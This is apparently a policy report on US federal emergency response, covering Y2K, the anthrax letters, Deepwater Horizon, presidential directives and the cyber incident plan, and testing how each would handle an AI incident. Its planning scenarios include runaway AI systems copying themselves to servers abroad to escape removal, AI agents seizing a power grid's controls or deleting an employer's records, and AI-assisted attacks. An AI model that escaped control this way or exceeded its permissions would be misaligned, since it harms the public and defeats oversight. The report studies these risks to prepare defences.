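From December 28 to January 4, emergency operations centers were open in all 50 states and five territories, with a FEMA employee at each. FEMA's headquarters team and ten regional centers were also at work, and they operated around the clock during the date change. The agency used about 800 staff and ran at the second-highest of its four levels of activation.

Reports went to an Information Coordination Center in Washington, which had 175 to 200 staff. The center assumed each sector was working normally, or "green", unless someone reported a problem serious enough to change its status to yellow or red. Its designers meant it to collect information, not make decisions, though many senior officials were in the room.

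*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, recorded hundreds of computer problems but no serious disruption. Some Medicare payments were late, credit card companies billed some customers twice, and several localities had trouble with 911. The fault also degraded a spy satellite system. FEMA found that one of its own systems, which it had thought was ready, could send reservists out in 1999 but not recall them in 2000.

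The Senate committee was too generous in concluding that the date change had "tested and stressed" the emergency management system. It was the first time that emergency managers in every state had been on duty together and in direct contact with FEMA before a single expected hazard, and it showed that FEMA could organize such a watch. But the agency did not have to respond to anything, so the night provides little evidence of whether it could have supplied fifty states at once.

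### Preparation or exaggeration

American government and business had spent about $100 billion on Y2K, and within days people were asking whether the money had been wasted. One emergency manager told Suiter he was already hearing claims that companies with products to sell had invented the problem.

Some of the warnings had been exaggerated. In *Panic in the Year Zero*, Bresnahan (1999) wrote that President Clinton had already made plans to declare a national emergency, although the FEMA testimony quoted in the article covered only what would happen "should it become necessary". Some expert forecasts were also badly wrong. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail, or 20,000 to 30,000 per million. Tests in the last months of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001%, or 10 per million.

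The experience of other countries is harder to interpret. Italy, Spain and Russia spent less per person than the United States, and many countries started late, yet they had few serious problems, which suggests that Americans had overestimated the danger. The Senate committee replied that these countries had less computerized economies and had done more work in the final two months than outsiders realized. They could also use tools and lessons from the countries that had gone first. Some organizations set their computers' clocks back, while others switched to manual operation for the night. Many failures abroad also went unreported. On an official website, 32 countries listed no incidents, although reliable news services had found problems in many of them.

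The committee, which had helped to lead the American effort, judged it justified. The evidence is more mixed. The double billing and FEMA's own reservist system showed that the fault in ordinary software was real, and owners had to repair it. The fear about chips was greatly overstated. Some American organizations could probably have spent less by waiting and copying others' repairs, but not everyone could have waited, since somebody had to develop the repairs first.

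Emergency managers had a simpler case for preparing. Suiter compared FEMA's watch to staffing a firehouse, because no one could guarantee that nothing would happen and a week of extra duty cost very little compared with the repairs. He accepted that a quiet night might make the public less willing to believe the next warning. Officials who warn about AI incidents face the same difficulty, because successful prevention can look like a false alarm to outsiders.

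### How an AI incident would differ

FEMA knew when Y2K would arrive, had about eighteen months to plan, and could schedule its staff for a single week. Midnight also reached New Zealand 18 hours before Washington, so American officials had time to see how other countries' systems performed. The date of an AI incident is unlikely to be known in advance. Governors could not keep every emergency center open indefinitely in case one occurred, so they would have to rely on people who had practiced beforehand and could be called in quickly.

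Programmers also understood the fault. "We know what the problem is, we know how to fix it," Michael Walker, FEMA's deputy director, told the House Committee on Government Reform. Programmers could search a program for dates, or set a test machine's clock forward and see what broke. The Navy rehearsed the date change in 1999 during battle group operations. When a large AI model causes harm, there may be no faulty line of code. The cause might be the model's training, the instructions or data someone gave it, or an attacker, and engineers might need days to tell which.

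Each system threatened by Y2K had an owner who wanted it to work. Even so, the Council needed a change in the law to get candid answers from companies, and most 911 centers had ignored FEMA's survey by the spring of 1999. An AI company would usually have good reason to cooperate too, and if its service failed, working through industry groups, as the Council did, could help again. That method would not help with a stolen model, or with copies running on computers without the owners' knowledge.

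Finally, the date fault could not react to what people did about it. Engineers sometimes introduced new errors while making repairs, but the fault did not move to another machine or undo their work. FEMA could therefore safely leave the computers to their owners and concentrate on the consequences. If an AI system were still acting, fixing the computers and handling the consequences would be much harder to separate. A relief team, for example, would need to know whether it was safe to reconnect a hospital's network.

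In one respect Y2K was a milder version of the same problem. Planners feared simultaneous failures but expected them to be scattered, so that states and FEMA's regional offices could handle most of them and send only the serious ones to Washington. Suiter later admitted that the information system would have jammed if all fifty states had reported at once. FEMA had not tested it for that because it seemed unlikely. It would be much more likely if a single AI service used in every state went down.

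## Who leads when no disaster is declared: the anthrax letters and the Deepwater Horizon spill

President Clinton put John Koskinen in charge of the government's Y2K work almost two years before the date change. An AI incident is unlikely to allow that much time. If the President declares an emergency or major disaster under the Stafford Act, FEMA coordinates the federal response. Emergency managers call an event without such a declaration a non-Stafford incident. The agency that coordinates the response to one is called the lead federal agency, and officials may have to choose it after the incident has begun.

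Non-Stafford incidents are fairly common. FEMA deployed to eleven of them in 2022 and 2023, according to a House subcommittee quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Two older cases show how leadership can go wrong. After the 2001 anthrax attacks, nobody was clearly in charge. The response to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill had a clear leader, but he worked under a plan that clashed with the National Response Framework.

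### The anthrax letters

In the fall of 2001, soon after the September 11 attacks, someone mailed letters laced with anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators. Five people died. The letter to Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader, contaminated offices on Capitol Hill, and staff could not safely return until the spores were gone.

Senator Barbara Mikulski asked at a hearing "who really is in charge" of the decontamination on the President's behalf. Christine Todd Whitman, head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), replied that overall responsibility lay with the Office of Homeland Security, a White House office that President Bush had created that October. The local coordinator was in charge on site, which at the Capitol meant the Sergeants at Arms, the chief security officers of the House and Senate. The EPA led hazardous materials work under the federal plan. Whitman's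 answer described the arrangements fairly but did not name a single person in charge.

The plan in force was still the Federal Response Plan, which FEMA had supplemented for Y2K. Its terrorism annex put the Department of Justice in charge of "crisis management", which covered the investigation and the threat itself, with the FBI leading at the scene. FEMA led consequence management. This division is easiest to apply when the attack is over before relief work begins. On Capitol Hill, the spores were still a danger in the building, and the FBI needed them as evidence while the EPA had to clean them up.

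The responders at the Capitol did not follow the plan. Participants were "generally unaware of its potential utility", according to a 2002 report organized by a Washington research institute and a Defense Department agency and quoted by the Congressional Research Service. For the first couple of days the Capitol Police managed the crisis without an incident command structure, the standard arrangement that gives each responder a task and a superior. FEMA gave the police useful technical advice but had no formal authority to coordinate the agencies. The Capitol Police Board then hired an outside consultant as incident commander, and the Coast Guard set up a command structure.

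All parties credited the consultant with an effective response. The consultant had no authority of their own over federal agencies, which is some evidence that a lack of legal power was not the main problem. Much of the early delay seems to have come from uncertainty about who was coordinating. In an AI incident, the President could reduce that uncertainty by naming a leader on the first day. But everyone at the Capitol wanted the building cleaned, and the people who controlled it had called in the responders. An AI company might be less willing to let outsiders in.

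### The Deepwater Horizon spill

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* killed eleven workers in the Gulf of Mexico. The rig sank, and more than 200 million gallons of crude oil escaped before engineers capped the well in July. The federal government responded under the National Contingency Plan, a separate plan for oil and chemical spills, rather than under the Stafford Act.

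Nine days after the explosion, the spill became the first "Spill of National Significance", a category that allows the government to appoint a national commander. The Secretary of Homeland Security chose Admiral Thad Allen, the commandant of the Coast Guard. His National Incident Command coordinated the whole federal effort. Below it, a Unified Area Command oversaw the Gulf region, and several command posts worked with local officials.

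Allen had difficulty because the oil-spill plan works from the top down, with federal officials directing the response, while the National Response Framework works from the bottom up. Gulf Coast governors and parish leaders knew the bottom-up approach well from hurricanes. Under the oil-spill plan, they had to fit their requests into a response that a federal commander was already running.

Allen concluded that trying to reconcile the two plans during a major disaster was "not a good business practice" and would probably lead to a worse response. He wanted the government to resolve the conflict beforehand "in law, policy, and doctrine". His advice is sound because it did not depend on which plan prevailed, although as head of the federal structure he had an obvious reason to dislike interference from below.

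FEMA played only a supporting role in the spill response. It sent a team to answer questions from local organizations and businesses, helped run community relations from New Orleans, and supplied public information officers and foreign-language help. Its staff already did this work after hurricanes, and none of it required knowledge of deepwater wells.

An AI incident could bring the same two approaches into conflict. One national team should shut down a faulty model used in every state, because fifty governors cannot each negotiate with the company, but local officials should move patients out of a hospital that has lost its computers. An AI plan would repeat the conflict Allen described if it put the federal government in charge of both tasks, or if it made federal help with the model depend on a request from each governor.

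### Directive 5: Homeland Security as coordinator

The government already had a rule for choosing a coordinator when the well exploded. After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush made the Secretary of Homeland Security the "principal Federal official" for domestic incidents, in *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5* (2003). The Secretary must coordinate the federal government's resources in a terrorist attack, major disaster or other emergency if any one of these conditions applies:

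- a federal agency acting under its own authority asks the Secretary for help
- state and local resources are overwhelmed, and the appropriate authorities ask for federal help
- more than one federal agency becomes substantially involved in the response
- the President tells the Secretary to take charge

Almost any serious AI incident would meet the third condition. If an outage at one AI provider disrupted hospitals and banks, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Treasury would both have work to do within hours.

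Bush's directive also ended the formal division between crisis management and consequence management that had caused trouble in 2001. It treats them as "a single, integrated function". But the Attorney General kept the lead in criminal investigations of terrorism, so the two kinds of work can still conflict. After an AI-assisted attack on a hospital, for example, FBI agents might want to preserve the infected servers as evidence while the hospital wants to wipe and restart them.

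The coordinator's powers are weak. The directive leaves every other agency's legal authority intact and keeps military forces under the Secretary of Defense. It also gives the Secretary of Homeland Security no means of assigning tasks to other departments, as Robert Roller, a FEMA planning chief writing in a personal capacity, points out in the emergency management publication Domestic Preparedness.

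Roller's account of the directive in practice is discouraging. The department first gave the coordinating role to regional officials, who were supposed to manage large incidents outside the Stafford Act. Few such incidents occurred, and the officials went to Stafford Act disasters instead. During Hurricane Katrina in 2005, one of them reported to the Secretary while FEMA's coordinating officer reported to the President. According to Roller, the official review said conflicts between the two roles contributed significantly to the loss of life. The department later dropped the program.

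During the H1N1 flu pandemic of 2009, Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano was the government's spokesperson until the Senate confirmed a health secretary. She had no control over the health officials who were using their own legal powers, which again made coordination difficult. Roller found that in the almost twenty years after Bush signed the directive, no Secretary of Homeland Security had taken overall charge of a major incident outside the department's core work. The four conditions would therefore be a poor guide to who would lead an AI response.

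### Directive 44: the agency with the most authority

Under Presidential Policy Directive 44, which President Obama signed on November 7, 2016, the President can name a lead federal agency for a non-Stafford incident, or the agencies involved can agree on one themselves. According to Roller, the idea is that the agency with the most legal authority over a type of incident should lead the response.

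The lead agency must appoint a senior response official, who sets objectives and priorities, decides which agencies need to take part, looks for gaps in the response, works with states and private companies, and serves as the main spokesperson. Mikulski was asking for someone like this in 2001. However, as with Directive 5, the official gains no new legal powers.

Obama's directive was unclassified, but the government at first gave it to only a small group of agencies, and some officials who were supposed to carry it out could not read it. The government later made it public, which removed one cause of the ignorance that the 2002 anthrax report had found.

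Obama did not withdraw Bush's Directive 5 either. If the President chooses the Department of Homeland Security as the lead agency, both presidents' directives apply, and they set different expectations. President Trump's order on disaster preparedness has put Directive 5 up for review, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO aims to streamline critical infrastructure resilience*. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described both directives as guiding the federal response.

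### Borrowing FEMA's staff

Few agencies that might lead an AI response have much practice at running a large emergency operation. Directive 44 deals with this by letting the lead agency borrow FEMA's people. FEMA must be ready to help when the head of the lead agency asks or the President orders it to. Some agencies can ask FEMA directly, while others have to go through the Secretary of Homeland Security. FEMA can limit its help to protect its own legally required work, so a lead agency that asked during a bad hurricane season might get less help than it requested.

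The lead agency normally has to pay for this help under the Economy Act, a law that lets one federal agency buy services from another. The Disaster Relief Fund is available only after a Stafford Act declaration.

FEMA's work for the Department of Health and Human Services in 2021 shows how such a loan works. Large numbers of unaccompanied children were crossing the southwest border, and the health department was responsible for housing them. FEMA sent more than 100 employees to help find shelter sites, oversee construction and manage operations. They helped add shelter space for about 27,000 children. The health department kept its legal responsibility and reimbursed FEMA.

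A big department could afford a similar loan of staff for an AI incident. If each person cost $1,000 a day, 100 FEMA employees would cost $9 million over 90 days. A small office with expertise in AI might not have that much, and arguing about the bill would waste time on the first day. Congress could avoid this by giving the likely lead agency an emergency reserve.

FEMA can also work alongside a technical agency. After a train carrying hazardous materials derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, the EPA handled the contamination. FEMA sent a senior response official and an incident management team, and helped check on families door to door. President Biden later refused Ohio's request for a major disaster declaration. In an AI incident, an agency that understood AI models could likewise deal with the model while FEMA staff handled planning, reports and contact with the states.

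### Which agency would lead an AI response

Several departments would have a reasonable claim to lead. The best choice would depend on what the AI system had done.

| Department | Claim to lead | Main weakness as leader |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security, including CISA | Directive 5; helps the owners of computer systems under attack | Little legal power over AI companies |
| Justice, including the FBI | Criminal investigation | Weak claim if nobody has committed a crime |
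| Energy | Restoring power | Little role once the power is back |
| Health and Human Services | Disease and medical care | Little knowledge of networks and models |
| Defense | Uses advanced models and has technical staff | Usually supports civilian agencies at home |
| Commerce | Has tested advanced models | Little experience of running emergencies |

Directive 44 works well for the more familiar kinds of AI incident. If a faulty control program causes a blackout, the Department of Energy can lead because it knows the grid and the utilities. If someone uses AI to help make a pathogen, the health department can, because it has the doctors and laboratories. For cyberattacks, a separate directive divides the lead among the FBI, Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office, according to Dark Reading's *Obama Issues Federal Government Policy For Cyberattack Response*.

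It is harder to say who would lead if an AI system were out of control but had not yet caused a blackout, an outbreak or some other familiar emergency. Directive 44's principle doesn't give a clear answer, because no agency has legal authority over AI models comparable to the Coast Guard's authority over an oil spill. The agencies could still agree on a leader. If they didn't, the President would have to choose, unless the government had already accepted a proposal to make one AI office the lead.

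Technical knowledge is also scattered across agencies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) reports that the Defense Department announced agreements in May 2026 with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. Defense Department staff should therefore understand well how these systems behave in daily use. The Commerce Department's AI center has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements. Neither using nor testing a model is quite the same as finding a copy of one on somebody else's servers.

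The company that built the model would usually know more than any of these departments, because it has the model, the records of what the model did and the engineers who trained it. Without the company's help, a federal leader would lack much of the information needed to respond. If the model runs only on the company's own computers, the company can also switch it off.

### Making the company work under federal direction

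Oil-spill law offers a way to use a company's knowledge without leaving the company in charge. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, passed after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, requires the President to direct all efforts, including private ones, to remove a spill that substantially threatens public health or welfare. In practice the Coast Guard or the EPA directs them. The company responsible does much of the work and pays for the cleanup. A federal trust fund can pay first and recover the money later, or cover the cost when nobody can find who spilled the oil.

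In 2010 BP, the responsible company, had the engineers and equipment to work on a well a mile under water, and the Coast Guard did not. Federal officials directed the response and government scientists reviewed BP's plans, but they could not simply have removed the company from the response. An AI developer whose model was causing harm would be in much the same position as BP.

Depending on BP made it harder to establish the size of the leak. For the first few weeks, the government's official estimate was 5,000 barrels a day, but government scientists later put it at more than 50,000. BP had estimates higher than the early official one, and it later pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over information about the flow. A federal leader in an AI incident would need people who could check the company's account of how many copies of a model were running and what those copies had done.

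The oil-spill approach would suit an outage at a large AI provider, or a runaway system whose developer was known and could still reach it. It would help much less with a stolen or freely downloadable model, because the developer could not recall the copies. A trust fund like the one for oil spills could help somewhat in those cases by letting the government pay for the response before finding someone to bill.

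Liability might also make AI companies slower to admit that something had gone wrong. Oil law counters this by making it a crime not to report a spill promptly. Before Y2K, Congress instead limited companies' liability for honest statements about their readiness. An AI law could do both, protecting early warnings and penalizing concealment. Either method would require Congress to act, since the two presidential directives cannot create new duties for private companies.

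### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, 2026. It is meant to coordinate federal efforts to keep the country ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Jay Clayton chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

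The Super Intelligence Force mainly gives advice. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) described a 120-day assignment to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Officials have not announced that it will run incident responses, and Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. Many people would probably still assume that it was in charge in a crisis.

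The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started the 120 days, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The deadline is therefore about February 12, 2027. At the same meeting, the members commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", so it could recommend who should lead when a developer loses control of a model. Members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

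The closest thing to a response duty is Michael's assignment to build a system through which AI companies would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. In October the task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". At the task force's meeting on November 12, Michael reported progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Members also discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Early warning would be an improvement, but someone else would still have to act on it.

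The task force's membership does not suggest an emergency team, since neither FEMA nor CISA is among the leaders. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, reported that experts worry the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The Justice Department has set up its own AI group, which serves as its main link to the task force (Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The task force also has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). Those divisions would make it harder for agencies to agree on a leader among themselves.

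Trump could still put Clayton in charge of an AI response. President Obama appointed a White House coordinator for Ebola in 2014 and sent a FEMA coordinator to Dallas, where the first American case had appeared. A White House appointee can settle disputes quickly because everyone knows the President backs the decision. But Directive 44 gives the lead role to an agency, which can sign agreements with FEMA and pay the bill. Unless Trump also named an agency, Clayton would be in roughly the same position as the Office of Homeland Security in October 2001, which had overall responsibility in Washington while others ran the response on the ground.

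## The federal cyber incident plan and where AI falls outside it

Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama approved on July 26, 2016, divides leadership of the federal response to a serious cyber incident among three agencies. The directive and the plan that carries it out are the closest thing the United States has to a plan for AI incidents, because AI systems are software and much of the harm they could do would pass through computer networks.

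### What counts as a cyber incident

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016) defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a network that endangers, or is about to endanger, the "integrity, confidentiality, or availability" of computers, communications systems, infrastructure that computers control, or stored information. This means the event has corrupted data, exposed it or made a system unusable, or is about to. A vulnerability that "could be exploited by a threat source" may also count.

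A *significant* cyber incident is one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Related incidents can qualify as a group even if none would alone. A fault in a shared AI model could therefore be significant if it caused modest trouble at each of 5,000 hospitals.

Neither definition requires an attacker. The directive's opening lists malfunction, human error and acts of nature alongside malicious activity as dangers to the country's networks. But most of the rest was plainly written with attackers in mind. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) presented the directive as part of Obama's work against "malicious cyber activity", and the directive gives the FBI a leading role on the grounds that a foreign state might be involved.

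Officials grade incidents on a six-level scale, which Matthews sets out in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. Incidents at level 3 or above count as significant. The AI examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the government.

| Level | Meaning | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, white | Unconfirmed or insignificant | A user reports, without evidence, that a chatbot attacked a website |
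| 1, green | Unlikely to have wider consequences | An AI agent deletes one company's files |
| 2, yellow | Could have wider consequences | The same agent has access to files at hundreds of companies |
| 3, orange | Measurable impact expected on security, safety or the economy | A shared AI service fails at hospitals in several states |
| 4, red | Severe, with significant consequences expected | AI agents shut down payment systems across the country |
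| 5, black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives | AI agents take over the controls of a regional power grid in winter |

The original 2016 scale also has columns for an adversary's observed actions and intended consequences. Officials could fill these in for a criminal gang, but a malfunction has no intent to record, and an AI system acting on its own might have a goal that nobody knows.

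### Three lines of effort

Directive 41 has federal agencies do three kinds of work at the same time, each with its own leader:

- **Threat response**, under the FBI, covers the investigation, the evidence, the search for whoever is responsible, and action to disrupt the threat.
- **Asset response**, under the Department of Homeland Security, covers technical help for the victims and the search for others with the same weakness. CISA now does this work, which the directive gave to an older center in the department.
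- **Intelligence support**, under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, covers what the government knows about the threat and what it still needs to find out.

A federal agency that is a victim has a fourth job, keeping its own services running. Private victims mostly do that themselves. The department responsible for their industry, such as the Department of Energy for power companies, tries to work out what the incident means for the whole industry.

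A Cyber Unified Coordination Group brings the agencies together for a significant incident. The National Security Council's senior committees can order one, as can the Cyber Response Group, a White House policy body. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) made the President's cybersecurity coordinator, or an equivalent successor, chair of the Cyber Response Group. Any two agencies that regularly sit on the Cyber Response Group can also ask for a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. This low threshold would help in an AI incident whose nature was still in dispute.

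The agencies must form a coordination group when a significant incident affects critical infrastructure operators whose failure could reasonably have catastrophic regional or national effects. The Secretary of Homeland Security identifies these operators. Obama's 2013 order setting up such a list barred the Secretary from naming commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services, which would seem to exclude a popular chatbot even if many clinics relied on it.

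Coordination groups have worked in practice. The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence formed one in December 2020 after Russian hackers got into federal networks through SolarWinds software. In March 2021, another group dealt with attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers, and the White House brought private companies into it. An AI developer could join a group in the same way. Membership gives nobody new legal powers, as is also true of the coordination groups under the National Response Framework.

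The response to the Exchange attacks also set the best precedent for removing a runaway AI system from other people's computers. In April 2021 the Justice Department announced that a court had let the FBI delete the hackers' back doors from hundreds of American machines without first asking the owners. But the FBI knew exactly what to look for, and the back doors did not move. A warrant would be much less useful against an AI system that could copy itself to a new server, especially one abroad.

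The cyber plan's biggest mismatch with AI may be in how it treats companies. Directive 41 assumes that a company at the center of an incident is a victim. Federal responders protect the company's sensitive information and "generally will defer to affected entities" on notifying other companies and the public. This makes sense for a robbed bank, which would otherwise hesitate to call the FBI. But an AI developer whose own model was doing the damage would be both a victim and the source of the harm, and it would have an interest in keeping quiet. The directive lets the government make its own statement when an important federal interest requires one, but it directs responders to coordinate their approach with the company as far as possible.

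### An update that never became final

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan expands on Directive 41's description of who does what. The Department of Homeland Security wrote it in 2016, before CISA existed and before Congress created the post of National Cyber Director, the President's main adviser on cybersecurity. By 2024 the plan badly needed revision.

CISA (2024) released a draft update on December 16, 2024, and later extended the comment deadline from January 15 to February 14, 2025. The draft kept the directive's lines of effort and lead agencies. CISA said it addressed the changes in policy and cyber operations since 2016. Officials told The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, that the draft was a general outline for "coherent coordination" and not a strict instruction manual.

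The comment period ended under a new administration, and CISA does not appear to have issued a final version. When Matthews described the government's arrangements in November 2026, he mentioned only the 2016 plan and the draft. The delay matters less than it might, because Directive 41 itself assigns the leading roles. But a revised plan would have been the natural place to explain how AI changes incident response, and the government has gone almost two years without finalizing one.

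In October, CISA was still recovering from major workforce cuts, according to *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026). In November, it gave its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and the agency's ability to respond, according to *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Internal guidance can speed up CISA's decisions, but it can't determine what the FBI, the Commerce Department or an AI company should do.

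### The 2021 declaration and its fund

Congress created a small cyber counterpart to the Stafford Act in the infrastructure law of November 15, 2021. The law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security declare a "significant incident" after consulting the National Cyber Director. The Secretary must find that one has occurred or is likely to occur imminently, and that other resources are probably not enough. No governor has to request the declaration. The Secretary must make the decision personally and publish it within 72 hours, without naming any affected company.

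A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the Secretary can renew it as often as necessary. It puts CISA's director in charge of coordinating technical help and opens the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund. The fund can pay for specialists to hunt through networks and analyze malicious code, with or without repayment from those they help, and for grants to replace hardware and software. Private companies are eligible, which makes the fund much broader than FEMA's aid in this respect. Before any declaration, the Secretary can use the fund to sign standby contracts with private response firms, some of which could cover people who understand AI models.

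The fund is small. Congress authorized $20 million a year from fiscal year 2022 through 2028, or $140 million over seven years, and the 2021 law supplied $100 million of that. One year's $20 million, divided among 5,000 hospitals, would give each $4,000. According to the U.S. Code, the money is available until September 30, 2028, and the power to make declarations ends on November 15 that year. Unless Congress renews them, neither would be available for an AI emergency in 2029.

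The fund covers an "incident" as Title 44 of the U.S. Code defines it, which means an event that jeopardizes information or a computer system "without lawful authority", or one that violates the law or an organization's security or acceptable-use policies. Directive 41 has no such condition, so software that does harm while running with its owner's permission could be a cyber incident for coordination purposes and still not qualify for the money.

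FEMA and CISA published separate advice for emergency managers in 2023, *Planning Considerations for Cyber Incidents*. The agencies advise managers to find out beforehand which local services depend on which networks, meet the people who run those networks, and plan how to keep the services going without them. They don't ask managers to become computer experts. This advice would work just as well for an AI outage. A county that has planned how its ambulances will find patients when the dispatch software is down can use the same plan whether a hacker, a bad cable or a malfunctioning AI agent caused the outage.

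### CrowdStrike: enormous damage and no attacker

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to the Windows computers its software protects. The software expected 20 inputs, but the update led it to look for a twenty-first. As a result, it read memory it should not have, and the computer crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had crashed often could not restart, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

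Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. Hospitals postponed procedures, 911 centers in several states had trouble, and Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over several days. Parametrix, an insurer, estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft had $5.4 billion in direct losses, 270 times the cyber fund's yearly authorization.

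The CrowdStrike outage was a cyber incident under the wording of Directive 41, and almost certainly a significant one. It reached the computers through a network, made them unavailable and did demonstrable harm to the economy. But CrowdStrike's chief executive said it was "not a security incident or cyberattack", which fits how most people use those terms. CISA shared repair instructions and warned about criminals exploiting the confusion with fake fixes. The government apparently did not form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group.

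It's hard to say what such a group would have added. The FBI had no culprit to pursue, and the repair had to come from CrowdStrike. Federal officials could confirm that there had been no attack, pass on instructions and look after the 911 centers without a formal group. The CrowdStrike incident supports the all-hazards view for cases where the company knows what went wrong and publishes a repair within hours, because the cause of the failure then hardly affects anyone else's job.

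Whether the 2021 fund would apply is more doubtful. Customers had installed CrowdStrike's software and agreed to receive its updates, so the company had lawful authority to change their computers. A lawyer could reasonably argue that nobody had authorized a crash, but a Secretary who wanted to help hospitals on the first day would prefer not to depend on that argument.

Such failures have become more pressing. Within six days in November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed worldwide, a software bug delayed online banking at JPMorgan Chase, a classified network went down at the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures at every airport in the country. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, reported that officials had tied none of these failures to hackers. The FAA's problem spread across 17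 of its 22 centers for high-altitude traffic, and airlines canceled about 12,462 flights after the stop, though not all because of it. Investigators suspected two sites that had flooded the network with data. At one of them, in Arkansas, a contractor had been installing a router.

AI's part in these outages is uncertain. Senator Mark Warner blamed a rush to patch flaws that AI is finding faster than anyone can safely repair them. A Microsoft executive ruled out AI tools as the cause of the company's outage, which Microsoft traced to a defect introduced in July. That defect fits Warner's explanation only if the July repair was part of the rush.

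The FAA case shows that the FBI can be useful even when there is no attacker. According to Kovacs (2026), in *No Signs of Hacking in FAA Ground Stop*, the bureau reportedly examined a software update, and officials found no evidence of hacking. Someone has to rule out an attack before engineers can treat a failure as an accident. After an AI failure, the same investigators would need to determine whether the model was faulty or an outsider had manipulated it, which is harder than checking a router.

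Nobody has the job of explaining such outages to the public afterward. The Cyber Safety Review Board used to examine significant cyber incidents, but the administration dismissed its members in January 2025 and has not announced replacements. Hanson notes that the board never reviewed an accidental outage. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey proposed a bill to create an independent board with the power to demand evidence. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a House bill of November 17, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by January 3.

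### Testing the definitions on AI

The next table applies the two definitions to seven events. To qualify for the fund, an event would also have to be significant and require more than the other available resources.

| Event | Cyber incident under Directive 41? | Eligible for the 2021 fund? |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents break into a utility's network | Yes | Yes |
| An outsider tampers with a medical chatbot's training data | Yes | Yes |
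| A faulty update crashes millions of computers | Yes, by the wording | Doubtful, since the owners had accepted updates |
| An AI agent with valid passwords deletes its employer's records | Yes | Depends on whether the deletion broke a law or policy |
| A shared AI service collapses under heavy demand | Yes, by the wording | Probably not |
| A medical chatbot gives dangerous advice, with no breach | Probably not | Probably not |
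| Researchers find a weakness that nobody has exploited | Possibly | Only if a significant incident is likely imminently |

Attacks by AI agents fit the federal cyber plan most easily because they need no new definition. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes agents that carry out several stages of an attack with very little human input. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no two-factor authentication. In a case like this, the FBI would look for the attacker, and CISA would tell other device owners to fix their passwords.

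The plan would still apply if no human were directing the agents, since Directive 41 defines an incident by what happens to computers, regardless of who causes it. Most loss-of-control incidents would probably involve some unauthorized use of computers and so would qualify. Responding to them would be difficult in practice, because investigators normally find out who is behind an attack and then use arrests, sanctions or diplomacy to stop them, and none of these measures works on a program.

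Suppose a company retrains its medical chatbot, and the new version starts recommending ten times the safe dose of a common heart drug. Patients die in several states. The company's servers are working, nobody has broken in, and no data has leaked. Federal information security law defines "integrity" as protection against improper modification or destruction of information, and the chatbot has given bad advice without modifying or destroying any information. The deaths would easily meet the test for a *significant* cyber incident, but that test applies only to events that qualify as cyber incidents.

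One could reasonably argue that the model itself was corrupted information if an outsider had slipped false data into its training. Here the company changed the model on purpose and through its normal procedures, so calling the result a breach of integrity would stretch the term considerably. If two chatbots gave the same fatal advice, the cyber plan would cover only the one that somebody had tampered with, and doctors would be unable to tell the two apart on the first morning.

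This gap may not matter very much. The President can call any group of agencies together without consulting a definition, and would certainly do so in a crisis with many deaths. Health officials could warn doctors within hours, and most companies would withdraw the model at once. On this view, the definitions affect only which agency issues the first memo and access to a fund too small to matter in a national emergency.

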